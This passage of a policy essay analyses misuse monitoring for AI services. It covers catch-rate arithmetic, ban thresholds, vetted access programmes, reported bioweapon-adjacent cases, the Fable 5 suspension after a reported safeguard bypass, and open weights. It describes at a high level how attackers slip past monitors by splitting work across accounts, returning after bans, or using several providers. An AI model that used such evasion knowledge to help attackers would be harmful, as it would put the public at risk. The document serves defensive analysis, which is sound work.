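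| Queries an attacker needs | Catch rate per query that keeps the chance of any escape among 200 attackers at 1% |
|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 9.4% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 1 | 99.995% |

These figures assume that the provider acts the moment it catches a query. Suppose instead that a person takes a day to review each flag and the attacker sends 50 queries in that day. Monitoring then has to catch the attacker within the first 50 queries, so the chance of escape rises from 0.6% to 7.7%, and about 15 of the 200 get through. Software that sends two queries a second would finish all 100 in under a minute. The provider should therefore suspend the account automatically while someone reviews the flag.

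The calculation also assumes that monitoring works equally well on everyone. If it misses every request from 2% of attackers, four of the 200 escape, however well it catches the rest. It is therefore better to test whole attempts than single queries. Greenblatt proposes a red team of experts in biology and in language models, whom the provider should very probably catch by the time they have made about 50 varied queries. If the provider had a 5% chance of catching each query, it would catch them 92% of the time.

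### The cost to honest users

Greenblatt supposes that a provider can afford to have people check 0.1% of queries, so he allows the monitors a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, someone who makes 1,000 innocent queries has a 63% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Suppose a biology service has a million honest users, who each make 1,000 queries a year, and 200 attackers, who each need 100 queries to finish. If the provider banned every account at its first flag, it would remove 632,000 honest users to stop 199 attackers. About one banned account in 3,200 would belong to an attacker, so a single flag can't justify a ban. Waiting for more flags spares honest users but lets more attackers finish.

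| Flags before a ban | Honest users banned, of a million | Attackers who escape, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 632,000 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 264,000 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 80,000 | 24 |
| 5 | 3,700 | 87 |

None of these rules is acceptable. If the second rule counted flags within each block of 100 queries instead of over the whole year, it would catch as many attackers as before, provided each attack falls within one block. It would ban about 46,000 honest users instead of 264,000, but that is still far too many.

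Human review is the usual remedy for false flags. The service would produce about a million of them a year, and checking each for five minutes would occupy nearly 50 full-time reviewers, which a large company can afford. The reviewers must also recognise attacks. If they dismiss half of the attackers' flagged queries, the real catch rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, and about 16 of the 200 attackers escape.

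Being flagged also harms honest users when it only moves them to a weaker model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sent many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a weaker model, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers. The safeguards had also caught everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result means. An update in August reduced these switches by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The same percentage cut to the 0.1% rate above would lower an honest user's chance of a flag over 1,000 queries from 63% to 14%. This is an improvement only if the new safeguards catch as many dangerous requests as the old ones did, and the drop in switches doesn't show whether they do.

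### What Anthropic found in biology

Anthropic's threat report includes five cases of researchers whose work could have supported biological weapons. The company believes no private firm had published such evidence about its own service before.

| Work | Who used the account | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible | A platform serving dozens of life scientists | Blocked the application |
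| Plans for experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | One researcher, over several weeks and thousands of messages | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | One of more than a dozen customers of a reseller | Let it through, and Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and software to improve them, mainly for painkillers | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Let most of it through |
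| The redesign of toxins by computer | A researcher in a national programme | Let most of it through |

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these people meant harm. They were working scientists, and the same results could help make a vaccine or a weapon. The company thinks users who talk openly of harm are usually unsophisticated, while capable users can make each request look beneficial. Some users may not know what their work is for. The Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

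Some people do state their purpose. The broadcaster Capital FM quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that users don't announce a plan to kill everybody the way a comic-book villain would. But it also reports that Google, in the same week, described a person who had asked Gemini for a complete guide to making biological weapons. A trigger on flagged requests works well against such a person.

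A limit based on the number of flags would have worked badly in most of Anthropic's five cases. The classifiers let three of the projects through, largely because Anthropic built them to keep novices away from known weapons. One blocked application and its link to a military research institute together prompted the chikungunya investigation, and no count of flags would reflect that combination. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for getting around its rules on which countries it serves. It would not have had such a simple reason to ban accounts doing the same work from a permitted country.

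Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it withheld the names of the institutions, so outsiders can't check its reading of them. A broader search better shows how hard it is to separate harmless research from dangerous research. Over 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. Anthropic concludes that state-linked researchers routinely get around its controls, but not that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer.

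A provider also can't tell from its bans how many attackers it has missed. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. To estimate how many attackers it missed, the company needs tests with known attackers, such as red teams.

### Why an account is a poor stand-in for an attacker

Many people can use an account that looks like one person's. The reseller in the orthopoxvirus case exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and one of its customers spent an hour on the grant application. A count for the whole account would have mixed that customer's requests with those of a dozen strangers.

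One group can also hold many accounts. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team of Russian freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight showed only ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who judged each account separately would have cleared those eight, and the team could have continued from any of them. If a provider cannot link a group's accounts, the group can divide harmful work among them and stay under every account-level limit.

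Sometimes the owner of a misused account is a victim. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters group stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning the account would have stopped them, but it would also have cut off the company.

Finally, a banned attacker may return. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May 2026, and the operator regained access within days. The arithmetic above assumes that a ban ends the attempt, which this case contradicts. An attacker who needs 100 answers and has a 5% chance of being caught on each will be banned about five times. If getting back in takes three days each time, monitoring delays the attack by 15 days but doesn't prevent it. If it takes two months, the delay is ten months, and many attackers will give up. Identity checks are valuable mostly because they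 lengthen this delay, by letting the provider ban the person rather than just the account.

Fake accounts appear to be easy to get. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and quickly moved to a second set when Anthropic banned the first. Copying a model takes millions of exchanges, so it may be worth more effort than most attacks. Still, a provider that doesn't check identities should assume that a ban will do little to slow a determined group.

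### Separate limits for vetted users

A virologist's ordinary questions resemble an attacker's. If they set off the monitors 5% of the time, as an attacker's do in Greenblatt's example, a flag doesn't help the provider tell the two apart. Anthropic concludes from its cases that a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. That conclusion favours the way Anthropic already sells its best model for biology, but the reasoning applies to any provider that can't tell what a user intends. Such a provider has to rely less on the subject of a question and more on who is asking and for what project.

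OpenAI does this for cybersecurity with a programme called Daybreak. These were its main tiers in late November 2026, according to OpenAI:

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have it | Any customer | Approved adults, organisations and governments | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions |
| Typical work | Reviewing and repairing one's own code | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | Authorised security assessments, research on software flaws |
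| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with separate approval |

After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects, and it then applies only to requests for which someone has switched it on. The permission therefore covers individual requests within a named project, which is much narrower than covering the whole account. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or use it in products for customers. A reseller like the one in the orthopoxvirus case would break these rules whatever its customers asked, so the provider could close the account without judging anyone's intent.

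OpenAI offers a specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* lists three conditions for access: an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper controls against abuse, and limit the model to approved users in secure settings. OpenAI at first accepted only American customers, but *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) says that eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply since September.

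Anthropic has one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the public version of Anthropic's model may look for software flaws but not write code to exploit them, and that it passes questions about biological research and development to weaker models. Members of the life sciences programme use Claude Mythos 5.1, which doesn't have the biology restriction. All the other safeguards stay in place, so a vetted biologist gets no extra help with hacking.

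OpenAI and Anthropic have disagreed about how many people to admit. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access to its cyber tools, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that advanced tools should reach defenders broadly, and that access should grow as trust and safeguards do. Broad access helps more defenders, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal and more chances to deceive whoever checks the applications.

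#### Exclusion

Vetting shuts out honest people. At its launch in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. Individuals can't normally get Daybreak Red, however skilled they are. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic offered laboratories discounts and free credits, but limited researchers in biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus models while it enrolled the first members of its access programme.

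Anthropic's own cases make this objection harder to answer. The people involved were working scientists, some at credible institutions, so a check of qualifications alone might have admitted them. To keep them out, a provider has to judge the institution or the country, which will also exclude colleagues who do ordinary civilian science, as most of the 35 research efforts were. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that Anthropic's chief executive has suggested relying on the procedures that pharmaceutical companies already use for dangerous materials. This is sensible for large firms but does little for a small university laboratory. A provider could help such laboratories by accepting a university's biosafety committee as a sponsor and limiting the researcher's access to the project the committee has approved.

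#### Privacy

Account-level limits require the provider to record what users ask, and identity checks require users to hand over documents. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that human review exposes private and sometimes sensitive material. It suggests that strict access controls may be more appropriate than detailed monitoring for classified work.

Anthropic has designed a system for business customers that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls and, by default, has the customer's own staff do any human review. This should work against a rogue employee at an honest company, but it is much weaker against a front company, whose staff would be reviewing their own misuse. For the most dangerous subjects, a provider could require an independent reviewer to see the flagged exchanges. Until the system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention,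 which leaves it little history to examine if a doubt arises later.

#### Compromised accounts

An account with fewer safeguards is more valuable to steal. If attackers took over one vetted account in 1,000 each year, a programme with 5,000 accounts would lose five a year, and one with 40 would lose one every 25 years. The real difference is smaller, because a single approved organisation may have hundreds of employees with access.

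OpenAI has tightened security accordingly. Individual members of its trusted cyber access programme must pass a government identity check and, since 1 September 2026, sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, which is much harder to steal than a password. Members who don't comply revert to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires organisations that use the API to connect from approved network addresses.

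A provider still needs usage triggers for vetted accounts, but they should track different signals from those used for other accounts. The Frontier Model Forum suggests watching for access from unexpected places and unusual patterns of requests. When either appears, the provider can put the account back on standard safeguards until its owner confirms that nothing is wrong. This would delay an honest researcher who is travelling by perhaps an hour, while preventing someone who stole the account from using its extra access.

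## Setting a limit on the whole deployment and linking it to user limits

Account limits restrain attackers one at a time, but the harm from a deployment also depends on the number of attackers. A developer can set a limit for the whole deployment first, then base account limits on how much of it a single attacker may use up.

### Dividing the total

The figures in this part are illustrative. Suppose a developer will accept 10 added expected deaths a year from one concentrated scenario, an attack that kills a million people. The model may then add this much to the yearly probability of the attack:

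10 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

If people make 20 attempts a year, each attempt is allowed to add at most 1 in 2 million to the chance of success. If they make 40, the limit halves to 1 in 4 million.

Nobody can measure uplift that small, so the developer has to turn the allowance into a requirement for its safeguards. Suppose the unprotected model adds 1 in 1,000 to an attacker's chance of success if they get every answer they need, and nothing if the provider stops them earlier.

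| Attempts a year | Added chance allowed per attempt | Share of attackers who may get every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 40 | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| 200 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 20,000 |

Every row allows one attacker in 100 years to get everything. With 20 attempts a year, Greenblatt's monitoring, which lets about 0.6% of attackers finish, would let one through about every eight years, which is about 12 times too often. The requirement at that rate, fewer than 1 success in 2,000 attempts, is hard to test directly. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need to run about 6,000 complete mock attacks without one succeeding. In practice it will test single queries or short sequences and calculate the success rate of complete attacks from those results, which is a reason to leave a wide margin.

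The developer can divide the total unequally. If two of the 20 attempts come from skilled groups that are harder to stop, it could allow each of those 1 in 400,000 and each of the other 18 attempts 1 in 3.6 million without changing the total. It should also reserve part of the total for days when a single jailbreak lets everyone past the safeguards. If it reserves half, each of 20 equal attempts may add at most 1 in 4 million on ordinary days.

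For diffuse harm, the developer can set the limit per account by dividing the total misuse it will allow by the number of criminal accounts. If it allows criminals answers to 100,000 harmful queries a year across the whole deployment, the limit is 200 per account with 500 criminal accounts, but only 20 with 5,000. A developer that keeps the limit at 200 while the number of criminal accounts grows from 500 to 5,000 could end up answering a million harmful queries a year.

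Dividing the deployment limit equally among accounts is stricter than necessary when most criminals make little use of the model. Suppose 4,500 of the 5,000 accounts make five harmful queries each, or 22,500 altogether. The other 500 accounts could then make 155 each without exceeding the deployment limit. The provider has to keep checking that usage follows this pattern, because a criminal who reaches the limit on one account has a strong incentive to open another.

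### Counting misuse across a service

A provider sees only the misuse that its monitoring catches. If monitoring flags 5% of harmful queries, 100,000 harmful queries produce 5,000 correct flags. But if the service also receives a billion innocent queries and monitoring wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it produces a million false flags as well. Doubling the misuse would then increase the total number of flags by only half a percent, too small a rise to notice.

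Reviewing a random sample of flags would reveal the change. Among 10,000 flags, reviewers would find about 50 real cases at first and about 100 after misuse doubled, a difference too large to be explained by chance. At five minutes a flag, reviewing 10,000 flags would take one person about half a year. The estimate of total harmful queries would still depend on the 5% catch rate. If the true rate is 2.5%, the 50 real cases correspond to 200,000 harmful queries.

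Greenblatt proposes a service-wide trigger of this kind for cybercrime. He expects that a provider may be unable to check the identity of every user of its main model. The provider would instead estimate the total number of criminal queries and the damage they do, and start requiring proof of identity once the damage reached a set level.

His trigger for biological weapons, as in the opening section, is more than three criminal investigations open at once. A provider that wants to improve its monitoring instead of closing its biology service could pay for more human review and raise prices to cover the cost.

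One problem is that the number of open investigations depends on how fast the police work. Suppose the provider detects nearly all of 20 attempts a year. If each investigation lasts two months, about three will be open at any time, and the trigger will keep going off in ordinary conditions. If each lasts two weeks, it would take nearly 80 attempts a year to keep three open on average.

Counting new cases in a fixed period would be better. With 20 attempts a year, the provider should expect five confirmed cases a quarter. A trigger set at ten cases a quarter would go off by chance in about 3% of quarters. If attempts doubled, it would go off in 54% of quarters. The chance of it going off at least once in six months would then be 79%.

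The definition of a case matters even more. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts in 30 days but could not be certain whether the people behind them "intended harm", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Greenblatt's trigger would have been met within days if each effort counted as a case, but might not have been met at all if only efforts with proven intent counted.

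A trigger based on detected cases also gives a provider an incentive not to look for them. Outside testers could counter this by running unannounced mock attacks and publishing the share the provider catches. Because four pranksters could set off a limit of three, the first response should be closer monitoring, and shutting down the deployment should require stronger evidence.

### Acting before the limit

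A provider that counts cases learns about attempts that have already begun. Clymer and colleagues propose responding before estimated risk exceeds the limit, which relies on a forecast. The developer's red team keeps the forecast up to date by searching black markets and social media for new weaknesses, as real attackers would.

The argument for this rule is that the developer can correct the deployment within a month, the developer's tests give a cautious upper bound on risk a month ahead, and that bound is currently below the limit. Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary stand-in for however long a real developer would need.

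The response time determines how early the trigger has to be. If risk grows by a factor *g* each month and the developer needs *m* months to respond, it must act once risk reaches:

limit / gᵐ

If the limit is 10 expected deaths a year and that number is growing 50% a month, a developer that needs one month to respond must start at 6.7 deaths a year, and one that needs two months must start at 4.4. The formula doesn't help if safeguards fail overnight. In that case, the developer has to rely on attacks being slow or cut off access at once.

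Closing a service is much faster than repairing it. A developer can therefore restrict access first and restore it after the repair, if it has already decided whom to cut off.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic cut off every user of a model because it could not tell which of them the US government wanted to exclude. On 9 June, it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether they lived in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

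The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland, Bloomberg) confirms that the Commerce Department imposed the rule in a private letter. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

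The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker public models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It argued that such a narrow finding was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

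On 26 June, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often in everyday programming.

None of the public accounts of the case mentions a stated limit that Fable 5 had crossed, so it does not test a service-wide threshold. It does show how hard it is to restrict only some users when the provider has not prepared for it. Nationality is easier to check than criminal intent because it is recorded in a passport. Even so, checking the account holder's passport might not have been enough, because, as The National Law Review points out, many companies build models into their own tools, which foreign employees may use without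 logging in to the provider's service.

The suspension also gives a rough idea of response times. Anthropic closed access the same day, but a repair that satisfied the government took more than two weeks. Some of that time went to negotiation, so it isn't clear how long the engineering alone would have taken.

Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. The scores could feed into an estimate of total risk, because the first two criteria mainly affect the uplift for one attacker and the last affects how many attackers benefit. Anthropic promises to start on countermeasures immediately for the most severe class, but its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using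 to devastate power grids or banks. Clymer and colleagues' rule would require a developer to act much earlier.

### Large services and small ones

A total limit affects popular services first, so it can seem to penalize success. Suppose two providers offer equally safe models, but the larger has 100 times as many users and attackers. Misuse is expected to cause 20 deaths a year through the larger service and 0.2 through the smaller. Under a limit of 10 expected deaths a year for each provider, the larger must halve its risk, while the smaller could let its risk per attacker grow fiftyfold and still comply. Attackers would then have good reason to move to the smaller service.

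It is reasonable for the total limit to require more of the larger service, which causes more harm, but the limit requires almost nothing of the smaller one. A minimum standard for safeguards that every provider must meet would fix that. The limit should also cover all of a company's deployments together. Otherwise, the company could split a service into ten parts and claim a full allowance for each.

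A limit on each user has the opposite fault, since it lets the total grow with the number of attackers. At 1 in 2 million per attempt, growth from 20 attempts to 200 raises expected deaths from 10 a year to 100. Per-user limits do have the advantage that developers can test how much a model helps one person, whereas they have to guess the number of attackers. They should still include that guess when setting the per-user limit, and they can recalculate the limit when evidence suggests more attempts than they assumed.

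### Attackers who use several providers

Each provider sees only its own accounts. In July 2026, the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published Antonia Juelich's study of how Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, uses AI. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and described using AI for weapons support, planning, security and reviews after missions. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that both of the group's main factions used several models.

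The evidence comes from former members' memories and concerns conventional weapons, whose harm is far below most catastrophe thresholds. The published summaries contain no claim that members switched between models to avoid detection, and members may have used whatever was available. Still, a provider can't assume that an attacker uses only its model or that each account belongs to one person. Researchers who monitor extremist channels told DW that members were sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

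Per-account limits are much weaker against an attacker who uses several providers. In Greenblatt's example, about 0.6% of attackers finish if being caught once ends the attempt. If five providers each ban the attacker separately and tell nobody, the attacker can be caught four times and still continue, and about 44% finish.

Pooling information would restore most of the protection. RAND (2026), in a report released on 18 August, proposes nine layers of defence against AI-assisted biological attacks, including monitoring how people use models in real time and sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* lists among the report's main findings that someone who tries several models and approaches several suppliers of synthetic DNA leaves signs that look ambiguous one at a time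 but form a pattern when an investigator sees them together.

Suppose a service has one attacker for every 5,000 honest users, and a pattern of questions is four times as common among attackers. If one provider sees the pattern, the odds are still 1,250 to 1 that the user is honest. If five providers each see it in the same person, and their observations are independent, the odds fall to about 5 to 1. That would justify an investigation but not a ban. The observations are unlikely to be fully independent, because a virologist's work looks suspicious to every provider, so the true odds that the user is honest would be higher.

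Providers could also use shared records to estimate how many attackers they miss. Suppose a provider has caught eight attackers in a year. The police and other companies have identified five attackers who used its service, and the provider had caught four of those five. This implies that it catches roughly 80% of attackers, which suggests there were about ten in total. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, but it would be better than the usual method of asking experts to guess.

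The risk also has to be summed across providers. To keep the public's total at 10 expected deaths a year, five providers would have to accept an average of two each. Simple addition can overstate the risk, since one attacker who uses all five services appears in five estimates. It can also understate the risk when an attacker combines partial help from several models and no provider thinks its own contribution mattered.

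Pooling faces considerable obstacles. A mistaken report could lock an honest researcher out of every service at once. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for a shared centre where government and companies would exchange threat information, partly because much of what governments know about malicious actors is highly classified. It describes the handling of Fable 5 as a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along. An American centre would also miss a good deal of misuse on foreign services. DeepSeek, one of the tools that former Boko Haram members named, is Chinese, and RAND's report finds that several of its measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

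Pooling will help less against the most capable attackers. RAND expects that well-funded groups and states can work around access restrictions, and that governments will have to deter them by raising the cost of an attack or the chance of being caught. So a developer should not count on account limits to keep a state's share of the total small.

### Open weights

Neither kind of limit works once a developer has published a model's weights, and Greenblatt says his methods do not help with such models. Steph Guerra, who led the RAND report, also tested several open-weight models with colleagues. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she says that their abilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

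In the example with 20 attempts a year, the unprotected model adds 1 in 1,000 to each attempt's chance of success, and safeguards have to cut this to 1 in 2 million. If attackers can remove the safeguards, the model causes 20,000 expected deaths a year, which is 2,000 times the limit. The developer must therefore apply the total limit to the model without safeguards before releasing it. The developer must also use the worst year it can foresee, because the number of attempts may grow and other people may improve the model, and nobody can withdraw it after release.

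The case for openness is that these models support independent research and let organisations run AI without depending on a provider. Guerra calls them a central part of the field. She also stresses that getting information is only one small step towards an attack, because a person would still need to obtain materials, make the agent and release it. If these later steps stop nearly everyone, the uplift may be far below 1 in 1,000, and a model release that looks unacceptable in the example could be safe.

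Screening orders for synthetic DNA is also useful because it works whichever model the attacker used. *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* (Ben_N, 2026), a forum post by a self-described outsider, proposes controlling physical materials first and broadly restricting access to models only as a last resort. But Ben_N makes an exception for open weights, and sensibly suggests separate thresholds for API access, commercial deployment and the release of weights, according to how hard each is to reverse. Tamper-resistant safeguards might one day let open models meet a looser threshold, although Guerra says it is unclear whether researchers will ever develop them.

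### What broad restrictions cost

A restriction on everyone also affects the people who defend against attacks. Anthropic says defenders use the abilities described in the Amazon report every day. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that scientists need the information behind a weapon to develop an antidote or a vaccine. Ben_N says that if companies keep using a model internally while the public has only weaker ones, society gets less warning of what is coming and less time to adapt.

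Critics said the Fable 5 suspension gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). If they are right, the suspension may have sped up the arrival of strong models that nobody can restrict. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default.

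Whether closing a service does more good than harm depends on how far its risk exceeds the limit. If the service is exactly at the limit of 10 expected deaths a year, closing it for 19 days prevents about half a death. If its safeguards have failed completely, as in the example with 20,000 expected deaths a year, the same closure prevents about 1,000. Both figures assume that attackers can't switch to another model. A provider slightly over its limit should therefore tighten monitoring or restrict one subject, and close the whole service only when a failure helps many attackers at once.

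Vetted access can reduce the disruption further. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before the public regained Fable 5. If the problem lies with general users, a provider that has already verified hospitals, security teams and laboratories could leave their access in place throughout.

### A two-level procedure

A developer can connect the two levels as follows.

1. Set a yearly limit for each scenario across all the company's deployments, and hold back part of it for failures that help every attacker at once.
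2. Estimate the number of attackers under the planned release condition, and use the upper end of the range.
3. Divide the remaining total among them. For concentrated harm, this gives the share of attackers who may get all the help they need. For diffuse harm, it gives the amount of misuse allowed for each.
4. Choose account triggers strict enough to meet that allowance, even if attackers open new accounts or use other providers. Apply a minimum standard however small the service is.
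5. Set service-wide triggers on new confirmed cases, on estimated total misuse and on forecast risk, early enough to leave time for a response.
6. Prepare the responses before release, starting with closer monitoring and moving through the loss of one subject and verified users only to closure. Rehearse them, including the step of telling the groups of users apart.
7. Recalculate when the model, the release condition or the estimated number of attackers changes.

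For open weights, the procedure stops after step 3. If the model without safeguards doesn't meet the allowance, the developer shouldn't publish it.

Several signs suggest that the limits are failing:

- Confirmed attempts exceed the number assumed in step 2.
- Mock attackers get through more often than the allowance permits.
- The police or another company find attackers whom the provider missed.
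- Banned users return within days, or many accounts stop just short of the limit.
- Repairs take longer than the response time built into the forecast.
- The company raises a limit soon after reaching it, without new evidence about the risk.

A long period without confirmed cases may mean that nobody is attempting misuse, or that monitoring is missing everyone who does. A provider that has caught nobody in a year should check how many mock attackers it caught in that period before it relaxes any safeguards.
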